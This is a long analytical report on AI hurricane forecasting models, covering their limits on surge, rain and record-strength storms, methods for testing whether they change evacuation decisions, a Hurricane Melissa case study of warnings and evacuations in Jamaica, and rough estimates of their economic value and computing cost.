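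Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, attributes part of the shift in deaths from surge to rain to better preparation on the coast, according to WLRN (2025). Chance also plays a part, because a single storm can change a decade's figures. Muller, Idzik and colleagues (2026), in *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, attribute 36% of deaths from 1963 to 2024 to rain flooding and 33% to surge. Rain flooding killed more than one person in 10% of storms, and surge did so in only 3%. Surge caused 41 of Hurricane Ian's 66 direct deaths in 2022, while rain flooding caused 65 of Harvey's 68 in 2017.

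Hurricane Helene killed 225 people in 2024 and caused life-threatening floods 500 miles inland, according to E&E News' *Helene, Milton marked one of the deadliest recent hurricane seasons*. In Georgia, however, wind was the main cause of death, mostly because trees fell on homes and vehicles.

PreventionWeb's summary of the 1963–2024 data reports no significant decline in deaths, despite the large improvement in track forecasts. Far more people now live near the coast, so the lack of a decline is compatible with evidence that forecasts prevent many deaths.

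WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts a storm's position, maximum wind, central pressure and size, but Alet and colleagues leave rainfall, surge and wind gusts to future work. Some general AI weather models forecast rain. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi among them, but not the public versions of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. A grid with points about 28 km apart is still too coarse to show which mountain valley will flood.

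How much rain a town gets also depends on how fast the storm moves. A rain area 120 n mi across takes 10 hours to pass over a town at 12 kt and 20 hours at 6 kt, so at the same hourly rate the slower storm drops twice as much rain. A forecast that gets the path right but moves the storm too fast can badly underestimate a flood.

### How storm errors become surge errors

The NHC forecasts surge with a separate model called SLOSH, which calculates how a storm's wind and pressure move water over the seabed and land. Its inputs include the storm's track, central pressure, size and forward speed. AI forecasts could supply these, but any errors in them would cause errors in the surge forecast.

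For steady wind blowing towards the shore over shallow water, a simplified formula is

surge height ≈ k × U² × L / h

Here U is the wind speed, L is the distance over which the wind pushes the water, h is the water's depth, and k is a constant that accounts for drag, gravity and the densities of air and water. With typical drag, a wind of 40 m/s (78 kt) blowing over 100 km of water 20 m deep raises the surge by about 1.9 m.

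| Change from that example | Surge height |
|---|---|
| Wind 10% stronger | 2.3 m |
| Larger storm, with wind acting over 130 km | 2.5 m |
| Water 40 m deep | 1.0 m |

Storm surge grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a 10% error in wind becomes about a 21% error in surge. An error in the storm's size can matter just as much, even if the track and maximum wind are forecast perfectly. A track error can move the strongest onshore wind from a steep coast with deep water to a shallow bay, where the same wind raises a much higher surge.

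A fast storm usually produces a higher surge on an open coast, while a slow one has more time to push water into bays and rivers. Forward speed also determines whether the surge arrives at high or low tide. A storm 360 n mi away reaches the coast in 30 hours at 12 kt and in 36 hours at 10 kt. Six hours is roughly the time between high and low tide, so where the tidal range is 1.5 m, a 2 kt error in the forecast speed could put the forecast water level off by 1.5 m.

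Because these errors combine, the NHC runs its surge model for many versions of a storm. Its public flood map shows a reasonable worst case, the depth that flooding has about a 10% chance of exceeding at each place. A more accurate track forecast would narrow the range of versions to consider and could remove some places from the map. Large AI ensembles might help too, since each member has its own track, size and speed.

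### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An AI model learns from past weather, so it may fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained it without data from any moment when a tropical storm's central pressure was below 988 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 3 or stronger in the coarse ERA5 record. For comparison, they trained other versions on either all the data or a set with the same amount removed at random but the strong storms kept. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

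The versions trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they still made them too weak. The version trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures much below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970 hPa in the same record. When it started from a storm that was already very strong, it predicted weakening. Its track and general weather forecasts were about as good as those of the other versions, so they did not reveal the problem.

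However, the model could learn from strong storms in other oceans. Versions whose training data lacked strong storms only in the Atlantic, or only in the western Pacific, did much better in that basin than the version whose training data lacked them everywhere.

In a 2026 study, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the rainstorm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Average rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. AI models may therefore be able to forecast a Category 5 hurricane on a coast that has never had one, but they may not be able to forecast a hurricane stronger than any on record anywhere.

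The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025. The newer AI systems forecast such storms much better than the restricted FourCastNet did. Allen and colleagues found that AIFS-TC, WeatherNext Cyclones and the official forecast had similar intensity errors at every storm strength, though the Category 5 data came from only two storms. Both AI systems roughly followed Hurricane Melissa's changes in strength near Jamaica, but they and the official forecast underestimated its peak. AIFS-TC also captured the slow weakening of Typhoon Ragasa, another Category 5 storm, while WeatherNext Cyclones did not.

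Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extremes. They attribute the results to probabilistic training, which avoids blurring, and to the extra data from past cyclones. But those data, like AIFS-TC's training data, include earlier Category 5 storms, so the 2025 season did not repeat the conditions of the FourCastNet experiment. A closer test would be to retrain WeatherNext Cyclones without the strongest storms in its training data and see whether it could still forecast Melissa.

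## How to test whether better guidance changes decisions

The US government judges the NHC's hurricane forecasts mainly by their average errors in track and maximum wind at 48 hours in the Atlantic. The NHC has targets for both under the Government Performance and Results Act, which requires federal agencies to set measurable goals. Both errors can shrink from one year to the next without anyone responding differently to the forecasts.

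The 2025 season shows that forecast accuracy targets are a poor measure of how forecasts affect decisions. No hurricane made landfall in the United States that year, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, so few American officials had to decide whether to evacuate a coast. The NHC missed its intensity target by almost 4 kt. Yet for Hurricane Melissa, the year's worst disaster, the NHC's intensity forecasts had lower errors than all the models up to four days ahead.

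The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017 tells NOAA to improve hurricane forecasts in order to reduce deaths, injuries and economic damage. Cangialosi and colleagues track how stable the official forecast is from one cycle to the next. But to find out whether AI guidance changed an evacuation order or a family's choice to leave, researchers have to compare what people did with what they would have done without the guidance. They can estimate this by replaying old storms, questioning residents, running exercises or simulating an evacuation.

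### Replaying past storms

A replay uses archived forecasts to work out which decisions an AI model would have changed:

1. For each threatened place, researchers calculate the deadline for a decision from the clearance time and the arrival of 34 kt winds.
2. They collect the guidance that forecasters had at that deadline, and produce one forecast with the AI model and one without it.
3. They apply the same rule to both forecasts, such as ordering an evacuation if the chance of hurricane-force wind is at least 10%.
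4. They compare both decisions with what the storm did.

Most decisions will be the same with or without the better guidance, so the result depends on the few that change. Suppose protecting a town costs $10m and prevents a $100m loss.

| Change in the decision | Hurricane strikes | Hurricane misses |
|---|---|---|
| From waiting to acting | Right: saves $90m | Wrong: wastes $10m |
| From acting to waiting | Wrong: loses $90m | Right: saves $10m |

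A simple count of changed decisions can mislead. If the AI model prevents eight needless evacuations and leads one town to wait when it should have evacuated, eight of the nine changes are right, but the towns are $10m worse off overall.

Flips are also scarce. Suppose the AI model flips 12 of 200 decisions, nine for the better and three for the worse. If each flip were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 15% of the time. With 24 flips, 18 of them for the better, the probability falls to about 2%. Both figures assume that flips are independent, but one well-forecast storm can change the decision in ten neighbouring counties at once.

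In the closest existing study, Golkar and colleagues replayed AI forecasts from 2024 under a fixed rule for sending out power crews. They compared lead times with each other, so their study doesn't show what the AI models added. More skilful outage predictions did not significantly improve where the crews went, which is why researchers should count decisions as well as errors.

For hurricanes, the difficult step is estimating what the NHC would have forecast without AI, because its forecasters had seen GDMI when they wrote their actual forecasts. The 2025 season is the best place to start because the NHC's consensus aids did not yet include GDMI. Researchers could therefore use HCCA, the corrected consensus, as a rough substitute for the forecasts without AI. For 2026, they would have to recalculate at least the simple consensus without GDMI.

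A replay can show that a better decision was available, but not that anyone would have made it, because real county officials do not follow a fixed 10% rule. They may call the NHC, watch what the next county does, or remember the criticism after the last false alarm.

### Surveys and choice experiments

Surveys after a storm can establish who left, when and what prompted them. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real hurricanes with 11 studies of hypothetical ones. People were consistently more likely to evacuate if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a risk area, saw others leaving, or expected the storm to affect them severely. Demographic characteristics had weaker effects.

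AI guidance is therefore likely to reach households through official warnings. A survey of residents cannot measure its influence directly, because hardly any of them know which models the NHC used or what it would have forecast without them.

A stated-choice experiment gets around part of this problem by varying the forecast. Researchers show each person a series of imaginary storms with randomly chosen features, such as the strength, the time to landfall and the chance of a strike, and ask what the person would do. They then estimate how much each feature changes the odds of leaving. A common model is

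ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bx

where P is the probability of evacuating, x is the forecast chance of hurricane-force wind in percentage points, and a and b come from the answers.

For a town on the forecast track, an 18% cut in three-day track error would raise the chance of hurricane-force wind from about 36% to 43%. Suppose half the households would leave at 36%, and b is 0.03. The seven extra points then add 0.21 to the left side of the equation, and the share of households leaving rises from 50% to 55%. This value of b is only illustrative, but the example shows how a large gain in accuracy could produce a modest change in behaviour.

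People may not do what they say they would in a choice experiment. Of the 17 factors that Huang and colleagues could compare, 10 had similar effects in real and hypothetical hurricanes. That is encouraging for research on those 10 factors, but it is also a reason not to rely on choice experiments alone.

Residents also misjudge the danger. Meyer, Baker and colleagues interviewed coastal residents as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012 (*The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception*, 2014). People overestimated the chance of hurricane-force wind at their homes but underestimated the damage it could do, and they thought wind was a greater threat than water. Many were ready for a short windstorm but poorly prepared for a flood, a mistake that a more accurate track forecast would not have corrected.

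#### False alarms

One argument for better guidance is that fewer false alarms would make people more willing to act on the next warning. The evidence for this is stronger for tornadoes than for hurricanes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different false alarm records. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

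In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied whether a false alarm changes how people respond to the next hurricane. In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina and then struck North Carolina. The false alarm from Bertha had little effect on South Carolina residents' decisions about Fran. One possible reason is that when a hurricane misses one town, residents can see the damage it does elsewhere and know the danger was real. Two storms in one season are limited evidence, and this result doesn't rule out an effect after five or six needless evacuations.

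#### Misreading the cone

People who misread the forecast map could also miss some of the benefit of AI models' added accuracy. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that many people focused on the line down the middle of the cone or took its edge as the limit of the danger. The centre line for Hurricane Charley that year pointed to Tampa, but the storm struck well to the south and surprised many residents there, even though they were inside the cone and under a hurricane warning.

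The cone's shape also misleads some people about the storm's size. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, showed people the same forecast in several designs. Those who saw a cone were more likely to think the storm would grow as it moved.

Smaller track errors make the forecast cone narrower, but the circles that form it are sized so that about a third of storm positions still fall outside them. If readers treat the cone's edge as a safety line, a better forecast moves that line closer to the track without correcting their misunderstanding.

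Removing the centre line from forecast maps may not help. In *Dynamic simulation as an approach to understanding hurricane risk response*, Meyer, Broad and colleagues (2013) had Florida residents experience a simulated hurricane on a computer, with news reports, maps and neighbours' opinions. Those who saw a track line prepared more than those who saw only a cone, even if they lived far from the line. Map designers would probably have guessed the opposite, which is a good reason to test new maps before a storm.

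### Exercises with forecasters and emergency managers

A controlled exercise can isolate the effect of guidance because researchers decide who sees it. The best examples come from severe thunderstorms. *Impacts of Phased-Array Radar Data on Forecaster Performance during Severe Hail and Wind Events* (Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 12 National Weather Service forecasters worked through two past storms as if they were happening live. Half received new radar images every minute and half every five minutes. The median warning lead time was 21.5 minutes with the faster radar and 17.3 minutes with the slower one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The group with faster updates also had a lower false alarm ratio.

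Nobody has yet measured how AI hurricane guidance changes warnings, rather than model errors. A similar test for hurricanes could give forecasters archived guidance for several storms, with GDMI included for half of them. Each forecaster would work with and without GDMI, so that one forecaster's caution would not bias the comparison. The researchers would have to rename the storms and perhaps shift the coastline, since any hurricane specialist would recognise Melissa's track.

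Researchers could next give one group of emergency managers the forecasts written with GDMI and another group the forecasts written without it, then record when each manager orders an evacuation and for which zones.

Small improvements in guidance may not measurably change decisions in such an exercise. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice with different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved the decisions and made people more willing to follow the advice. How forecasters present AI guidance could therefore matter as much as a modest gain in its accuracy.

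The main weakness of exercises is their lack of realism. Participants don't face an angry mayor or the cost of closing a port, and they know that someone is watching. Few experts are available to recruit, and a result from 12 forecasters can depend on two or three of them.

The NHC could collect similar evidence during real storms. In randomly chosen forecast cycles, a forecaster would write down a provisional track and intensity before opening the AI guidance, then finish the forecast as usual. The published forecast would still use all the available information, and comparing it with the provisional one would show what the AI guidance changed. After the first few cycles, the method would understate the model's influence because the forecaster would still remember the AI forecast from six hours earlier. Writing the provisional forecast would also use part of the three-hour window for preparing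 the final one.

### Simulated evacuations

An agent-based model simulates many households, officials and vehicles, each following its own rules. Researchers can run the same hurricane hundreds of times and change only the forecast, which is impossible with a real storm.

Austin Harris, Rebecca Morss of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and colleagues have built several models of this kind. In *An agent-based modeling framework for examining the dynamics of the hurricane-forecast-evacuation system*, Harris, Roebber and Morss (2022) linked a storm and its forecasts to officials, households and traffic on a simplified map of Florida. The simulated evacuation matched the broad patterns of the real one before Hurricane Irma in 2017.

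Suppose 60,000 cars have to leave an area by a road that carries 2,500 an hour. If the road runs full from the moment of the order, the evacuation takes 24 hours.

| Situation | Cars leaving | Hours before the winds | Cars still in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 60,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Order six hours earlier | 60,000 | 26 | 0 |
| Order 12 hours earlier | 60,000 | 32 | 0 |
| Same time, 20% fewer cars in the zone | 48,000 | 20 | 0 |
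| Six hours earlier, 20% more people persuaded to leave | 72,000 | 26 | 7,000 |

The first six hours are enough to get everyone out, so the next six add nothing. A more precise forecast that shrinks the evacuation zone to exclude a fifth of the cars works as well as an earlier order. More people reach safety in the last row than in any other, but 7,000 cars are still in the area, so an agency that counted only the cars left behind would miss most of the benefit.

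Researchers can prove only so much with the model, because its results depend on the rules they build into it. If they assume that households respond strongly to a higher strike probability, better forecasts will change many households' decisions in the simulation. That assumption has to come from surveys or real behaviour, so any weaknesses in those data also affect the simulation. Matching Irma's evacuation is a useful check, but several sets of rules could reproduce the evacuation for a single storm. Simulations are most convincing on traffic and timing, where the inputs are easier to measure.

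### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

Researchers will never have nearly enough hurricanes for the simplest test, which is to compare evacuation rates before and after the NHC began using AI models.

Suppose AI guidance raises the evacuation rate from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent households in each group is

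n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That looks manageable. But households facing the same storm are not independent, because they see the same forecasts, receive the same orders and live through the same week. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of households surveyed per storm and ρ is the correlation between them. With 500 households per storm and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. Each group then needs about 79,500 households, or roughly 160 storms.

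At an average evacuation rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the rate varies between storms with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, three times the effect the researchers want to find. Surveying more households per storm barely helps, because even with an unlimited number, each group would need about 156 storms. The continental United States had 31 hurricane landfalls from 2005 to 2022, and at that pace it would take more than 90 years to get that many storms for one group.

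Comparing evacuation rates before and after forecasters adopt AI cannot isolate its effect, because the rates also respond to hotel prices, new roads, a redesigned forecast map and the memory of the last hurricane.

Comparisons within a storm avoid most of the problem because everyone faces the same hurricane. Molina and Rudik do this by comparing counties with different forecast errors. A randomised trial could go further. Withholding an official warning would be unethical, but an agency could send a random half of the volunteers in a threatened area an additional message, such as the probability of hurricane-force wind from an AI ensemble. With 250 people in each half, about seven storms would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference, provided the message had a similar effect in each storm and neighbours did not pass it on.

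### Hurricane Melissa: guidance and forecasts

Google DeepMind cites Hurricane Melissa as proof of its model's value. Melissa became a tropical storm in the central Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and came ashore in western Jamaica at 1725 UTC on 28 October. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives its winds at landfall as 185 miles an hour (160 kt), which equals the Atlantic record.

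Melissa's track was hard to forecast because the winds steering the storm were weak and partly cancelled each other out. The US global model (GFS) kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its average five-day track error was more than 500 miles, according to Michael Lowry, quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* (2025). NHC forecasters discounted the GFS predictions.

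Forecasters recorded in their notes how they used Google DeepMind's model. The table uses three of these notes, all written by Philippe Papin in 2025: the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10*, *Discussion Number 13* and *Discussion Number 17*.

| Released (UTC) | Time to landfall | Google DeepMind's ensemble | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 2100 | 116 h | Mean track jumps from the northeast side of the guidance to the southwest side; all 50 members reach at least Category 3 | Category 4 near western Jamaica in five days |
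| 24 October, 1500 | 98 h | Every member reaches at least Category 4 | 130 kt near western Jamaica in four days |
| 25 October, 1500 | 74 h | About 40 of 50 members reach Category 5 | Landfall in Jamaica as a strong Category 4 |

Papin described the track forecast of 24 October as roughly a blend of HCCA and GDMI. Its four-day position was wrong by only 11 n mi, an extraordinary result for what was then a disorganised 40 kt storm. Some of that accuracy was luck. The official forecast issued a day later, with more information, put the storm about 67 n mi farther east-northeast at the same moment, so its error must have been between 56 and 78 n mi. Melissa's average five-day error was about 100 n mi, which *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) put at half the usual figure. That average is better evidence of a good forecast than the single position.

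The intensity forecasts were bold but still too low. The 130 kt forecast of 24 October was 30 kt below the strength at landfall, so the wind pressure on buildings was about 50% higher than forecast. On 25 October Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast" Category 5 because the track was uncertain. The NHC forecast Category 5 soon afterwards, nearly three days before landfall. This was the first time it had done so for a storm that was only a Category 1 hurricane at the time.

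### What Jamaica did with the warning

Jamaica was under a hurricane watch from 23 October and a hurricane warning from 8 pm local time on 24 October, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #1* (2025), published the day before the storm struck. The warning came so early, about 88 hours before landfall, partly because Melissa was moving slowly and forecasters thought strong winds could reach the island by the weekend, well ahead of the centre.

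Public institutions acted quickly. Hospitals treated only emergencies from 23 October and began discharging patients who could safely leave. The prime minister declared the whole island a threatened area on 24 October.

The prime minister ordered evacuations later, on Sunday 26 October. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Mandatory Evacuation Order for Specified Vulnerable Communities* (2025) lists seven communities, all in Kingston, St Andrew, St Catherine and Clarendon, in the centre and east of the island. Melissa came ashore in Westmoreland, in the west. The official forecast from the day before the order had put the centre of the storm over Clarendon by Tuesday morning, so it may have influenced the choice of communities. Or the government may have chosen communities that it already knew would flood in almost any hurricane.

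Officials also asked people elsewhere to leave. The Gleaner (2025) reported that the state bus company had received only four evacuation calls since Saturday, and that residents of Flagaman, on the coast of St Elizabeth, refused to board the buses sent for them. A local councillor told Small (2025) that about 180 people had gone to shelters from Rocky Point and Portland Cottage, two of the communities under the mandatory order. The Jamaica Observer's *'Not our first hurricane'* (2025) described residents who intended to stay at home even though they had heard that Melissa could be the worst storm in the island's history.

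The number of people in official shelters rose mostly after the time for an orderly evacuation had passed.

| Time | People in shelters | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 27 October | 972 | 0.03% |
| 28 October, morning | Almost 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 28 October, evening | Almost 15,000 | 0.5% |
| Later peak | About 25,000 | 0.9% |

The later figures come from The Gleaner's *Almost 6,000 Jamaicans now in shelters* (2025), its evening report, *Almost 15,000 Jamaicans in emergency shelters arising from Melissa* (2025), and Resumen English's *Why Hurricanes Rarely Kill in Cuba*. On 27 October, four of the 14 parishes had nobody in their shelters. On the morning of landfall, the shelters held less than an eighth of the more than 50,000 people the government expected the storm to displace. Shelter counts leave out people who went to relatives or friends, and nobody seems to have counted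 them.

Melissa hit eastern Cuba a day after Jamaica. Cuban authorities moved nearly 700,000 people well in advance, according to the WMO's *Brief Preliminary Report on Hurricane Melissa's passage through Eastern Cuba*, and the hurricane killed one person in the country. Cuba had longer to prepare than Jamaica and the storm had weakened to Category 3, so the difference in deaths is not a fair measure of the difference in policy. But the gap in evacuation is far too large for forecast accuracy to explain. Resumen English attributes it largely to Cubans' participation in official evacuations and to Jamaicans' lower trust in the authorities.

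Melissa killed 95 people, including 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The storm's centre never came ashore in Haiti, where the deaths followed severe flooding. The NHC had warned of catastrophic flash floods in southwestern Haiti since at least 23 October. The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage in Jamaica at $8.8bn, or 41% of a year's GDP. By March 2026 the estimate, including wider economic losses, had reached $12.2bn, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

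The IDB also reports that Hurricane Gilbert, a weaker storm, caused damage worth 65% of Jamaica's GDP in 1988, compared with 57% for Melissa. The difference is not good evidence that better forecasts reduced the damage, because Gilbert travelled the length of the island while Melissa crossed only its western end, and Jamaica's economy and buildings had changed a great deal in 37 years.

### Did the AI model enable the warning?

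Google DeepMind stated in August 2026 that its model helped the NHC predict Melissa's rapid intensification and landfall, and "enabled the NHC to issue an advance warning". The first claim is well supported. Papin named GDMI as a basis for his track and intensity forecasts, and Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the model gave forecasters extra confidence to be unusually aggressive.

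The forecasters' notes cast doubt on the second part, which implies that without the model the advance warning would have come later or not at all. When GDMI's mean track shifted southwest on 23 October, it ended up very close to the track from the European physics-based model, so forecasters already had a similar track from another respected model. They also had HCCA, which did not include GDMI that season.

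Some physics-based regional models predicted an even stronger storm. Lowry (2025), in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*, described an early official forecast that was stronger than both GDMI and HCCA but weaker than the regional model HAFS. Something other than GDMI's average must have persuaded forecasters to go above it that day. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin credit both the regional models and the AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to make bolder forecasts.

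The hurricane warning also did not require a forecast of an extreme storm, since an official forecast of a Category 2 hurricane near Jamaica would have justified the same warning at the same time. The AI ensemble could have made the accompanying message more alarming, which may have mattered a great deal, but that is a different effect from issuing the warning earlier.

Some of Jamaica's preparations began before the model's forecast had settled. The health ministry opened its emergency centre at 10 am on 23 October, six hours before the NHC released its discussion reporting GDMI's abrupt shift.

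Google DeepMind gave a fuller account in May 2026 in *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, which also credited HAFS, satellites and reconnaissance aircraft. According to this account, the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% at three days. Papin's note from about three days ahead puts the share of ensemble members reaching Category 5 at any point at roughly 80%. The two accounts may use different runs or definitions, and readers can't check the claim without knowing which ones each used.

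In an article on PreventionWeb, Jamaica's environment minister, Matthew Samuda, credited another tool, the island's own weather radar. He said that it had made a major difference, and that the national Met Service could warn people for ten days before landfall without depending solely on the NHC. The radar cannot account for the earliest warnings, because its range is only a few hundred kilometres and Melissa had not yet formed ten days before landfall. It did help later, when Papin used images from Kingston's radar on 25 October to judge how well organised the storm was.

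Google DeepMind's model probably improved the official forecast and made forecasters more willing to predict an extreme storm, but the available evidence does not show that it led to an earlier warning for Jamaica.

A test of whether GDMI changed decisions would start with the archived HCCA forecast for each cycle. If HCCA's position on 24 October was already close to the official one, GDMI made little difference, but if it was 100 n mi away, GDMI mattered a lot. Next, forecasters would work through a disguised version of Melissa, some with GDMI and some without, and decide when to recommend a watch and a warning. If those with GDMI made their recommendations one forecast cycle earlier, that would be a direct estimate of six hours of warning time gained.

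Researchers would then need Jamaica's records of when officials made each decision and which forecast they had at the time. The Met Service's director, Evan Thompson, told Google DeepMind that early evacuation and better preparation save lives and livelihoods. That is surely true in general, but it doesn't identify an evacuation that happened sooner because of the model.

The evidence on households is weaker still. Four Jamaican research firms surveyed more than 500 people in the worst-hit parishes in November 2025. Respondents praised the early warnings, and many thought the warnings had reduced the loss of life, according to Our Today's *Government gets B- for hurricane relief* (2025). A commentary in The Gleaner (2025) argued instead that preparedness and coordination had failed despite days of notice. Both are opinions formed after the disaster. A more useful survey would ask when each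 household first heard that the storm could be catastrophic, what it did in the next 24 hours, and what it had left to do when the wind arrived. An earlier forecast could have helped households that ran out of time, but not those that had decided days before to stay at home.

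## What AI guidance adds, what it costs and who can use it

Nobody has measured how much money AI hurricane guidance saves. A rough estimate, based on forecast errors from 2025 and Molina and Rudik's work on past hurricanes, is about $360m in an average year in the United States, with a plausible range of about $30m to $800m. The computing costs far less than that, though the AI model also depends on observations and analyses that public agencies pay for.

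### An estimate for the United States

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

annual value = cut in forecast uncertainty (%) × value of each 1% cut × hurricane landfalls per year × share of the gain that comes in time

The cut in uncertainty is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what the NHC would have forecast without AI. Over 2023–25, its official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the simple consensus and the corrected consensus, HCCA. Neither consensus included Google DeepMind's model in 2025, when official track errors at one, two and three days ahead averaged about 5% lower than HCCA's and 17% lower than the simple consensus's. The middle case assumes that AI cut the official track error by 10%.

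Molina and Rudik's values apply to uncertainty about the wind in each county, which depends on the storm's intensity and size as well as its track. AI did little to improve the official intensity forecast in 2025, so wind uncertainty probably fell by less than track error did. The middle case assumes it fell by half as much, which gives a 5% cut. The low case is a 1% cut, a quarter of the 5% track gain, and the high case is a 12% cut, about three-quarters of the 17% gain.

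The value of a 1% cut comes from Molina and Rudik's finding that faster progress since 2007 saved $2bn per hurricane. Errors fell by 3% a year instead of 0.4%, so after eight years, about halfway through their period, uncertainty was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. In their formula the cost of uncertainty grows with its square. If R is the cost that remains, then

R / 0.81² − R = $2bn, so R ≈ $3.8bn

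A further 1% cut in uncertainty would remove about 2% of R, or $76m per hurricane. But Molina and Rudik also report that the standard deviation of the wind forecasts, which is the quantity in their formula, fell by 4.5% a year. At that rate, the same $2bn came from a larger improvement, so a 1% cut is worth only $42m. The middle case uses $60m. The low and high cases also allow for the statistical uncertainty in the $2bn.

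Hurricanes made 31 landfalls in the continental United States in the 18 years from 2005 to 2022, an average of 1.7 a year. With so few storms, the long-run average could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.3.

The last input is the share of the gain that comes before people have to decide. Molina and Rudik's estimate already reflects how people used earlier improvements, so this share only needs to account for the AI gain coming at shorter lead times than those improvements did. GDMI's Atlantic advantage over the official forecast was large at two and three days, which is too late for the slowest evacuations, and almost gone at four. The middle case counts 70% of the gain.

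All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Annual value if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in wind uncertainty due to AI | 1% | 5% | 12% | $70m–$860m |
| Value of each 1% cut, per hurricane | $15m | $60m | $120m | $90m–$710m |
| Landfalls per year | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | $230m–$480m |
| Share that comes in time | 40% | 70% | 100% | $200m–$510m |
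| **Annual value** | **$7m** | **$360m** | **$3.3bn** | |

The estimate is most sensitive to the cut in uncertainty, so the best way to improve it would be to find out what forecasters would have predicted without the AI model. It is almost as sensitive to the value of a 1% cut. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If they vary independently, combining their ranges on a logarithmic scale gives a range of roughly $30m to $800m.

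A calculation from individual counties gives a lower figure than the middle case. Near a hurricane's forecast track, the average wind uncertainty is 4.3 m/s, and Molina and Rudik value each 1 m/s reduction at $44m per county. A 5% cut in uncertainty is therefore worth about $9.5m in each county that gets hurricane-force wind. If we assume ten such counties per hurricane, the annual value is about $110m. The low case also deserves some weight because AI's gains have been in track forecasts, and Molina and Rudik found a measurable value for better track forecasts in only some versions of their analysis.

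Individual years will differ from the average. Six of the hurricanes in Molina and Rudik's data struck in 2020, while none struck the United States in 2025. The estimate leaves out ships, offshore platforms and countries other than the United States.

### Why the comparison matters

Press reports often compare Google DeepMind's model with the US global model, the GFS. TechSpot, for example, reported a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy in which the AI model's five-day track error averaged 165 n mi in the 2025 Atlantic season, against 360 n mi for the GFS. The final figures from Cangialosi and colleagues are similar, but they also include better alternatives to the GFS.

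| Five-day Atlantic track forecast, 2025 | Mean error |
|---|---|
| US global model (GFSI) | 362.3 n mi |
| European global model (EMXI) | 174.5 n mi |
| GDMI | 173.1 n mi |
| NHC official forecast | 168.5 n mi |

GDMI's error was 52% lower than the GFS's and 1% lower than the European model's. The GFS performed unusually badly that year. Over 2023–25 as a whole, its Atlantic track forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of the better regional models.

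Comparing AI with the GFS would greatly inflate the estimate of AI's value, because NHC forecasters had several better sources than the GFS. At three days, GDMI's error was 48% lower than the GFS's. Halving that figure to estimate the reduction in wind uncertainty, and keeping the other inputs at their middle values, gives $1.7bn a year. That would be AI's value to a country whose forecasters had only the GFS and followed it without question.

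GDMI's lead over the official forecast, about nine hours at three days, understates what AI guidance adds, because the official forecast already uses the AI model. Suppose forecasters would have had an error of 95 n mi without AI, the AI model has an error of 67, and the official forecast that uses it has an error of 81. The AI model has cut the official error by 14 n mi. Its remaining lead, also 14 n mi, is the part of its advantage that forecasters did not use. If they had followed the model completely, that lead would be zero, even though AI would have cut the official error by the full 28 n mi.

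### What it costs to run

Alet and colleagues report that one 15-day forecast takes about a minute on a single Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for AI. They use 64 chips in parallel for the standard 50-member ensemble and 256 for the 1,000-member one. The 1,000-member ensemble therefore takes about 17 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, each run would cost about $83, and four runs a day through the six-month Atlantic season would cost about $60,000.

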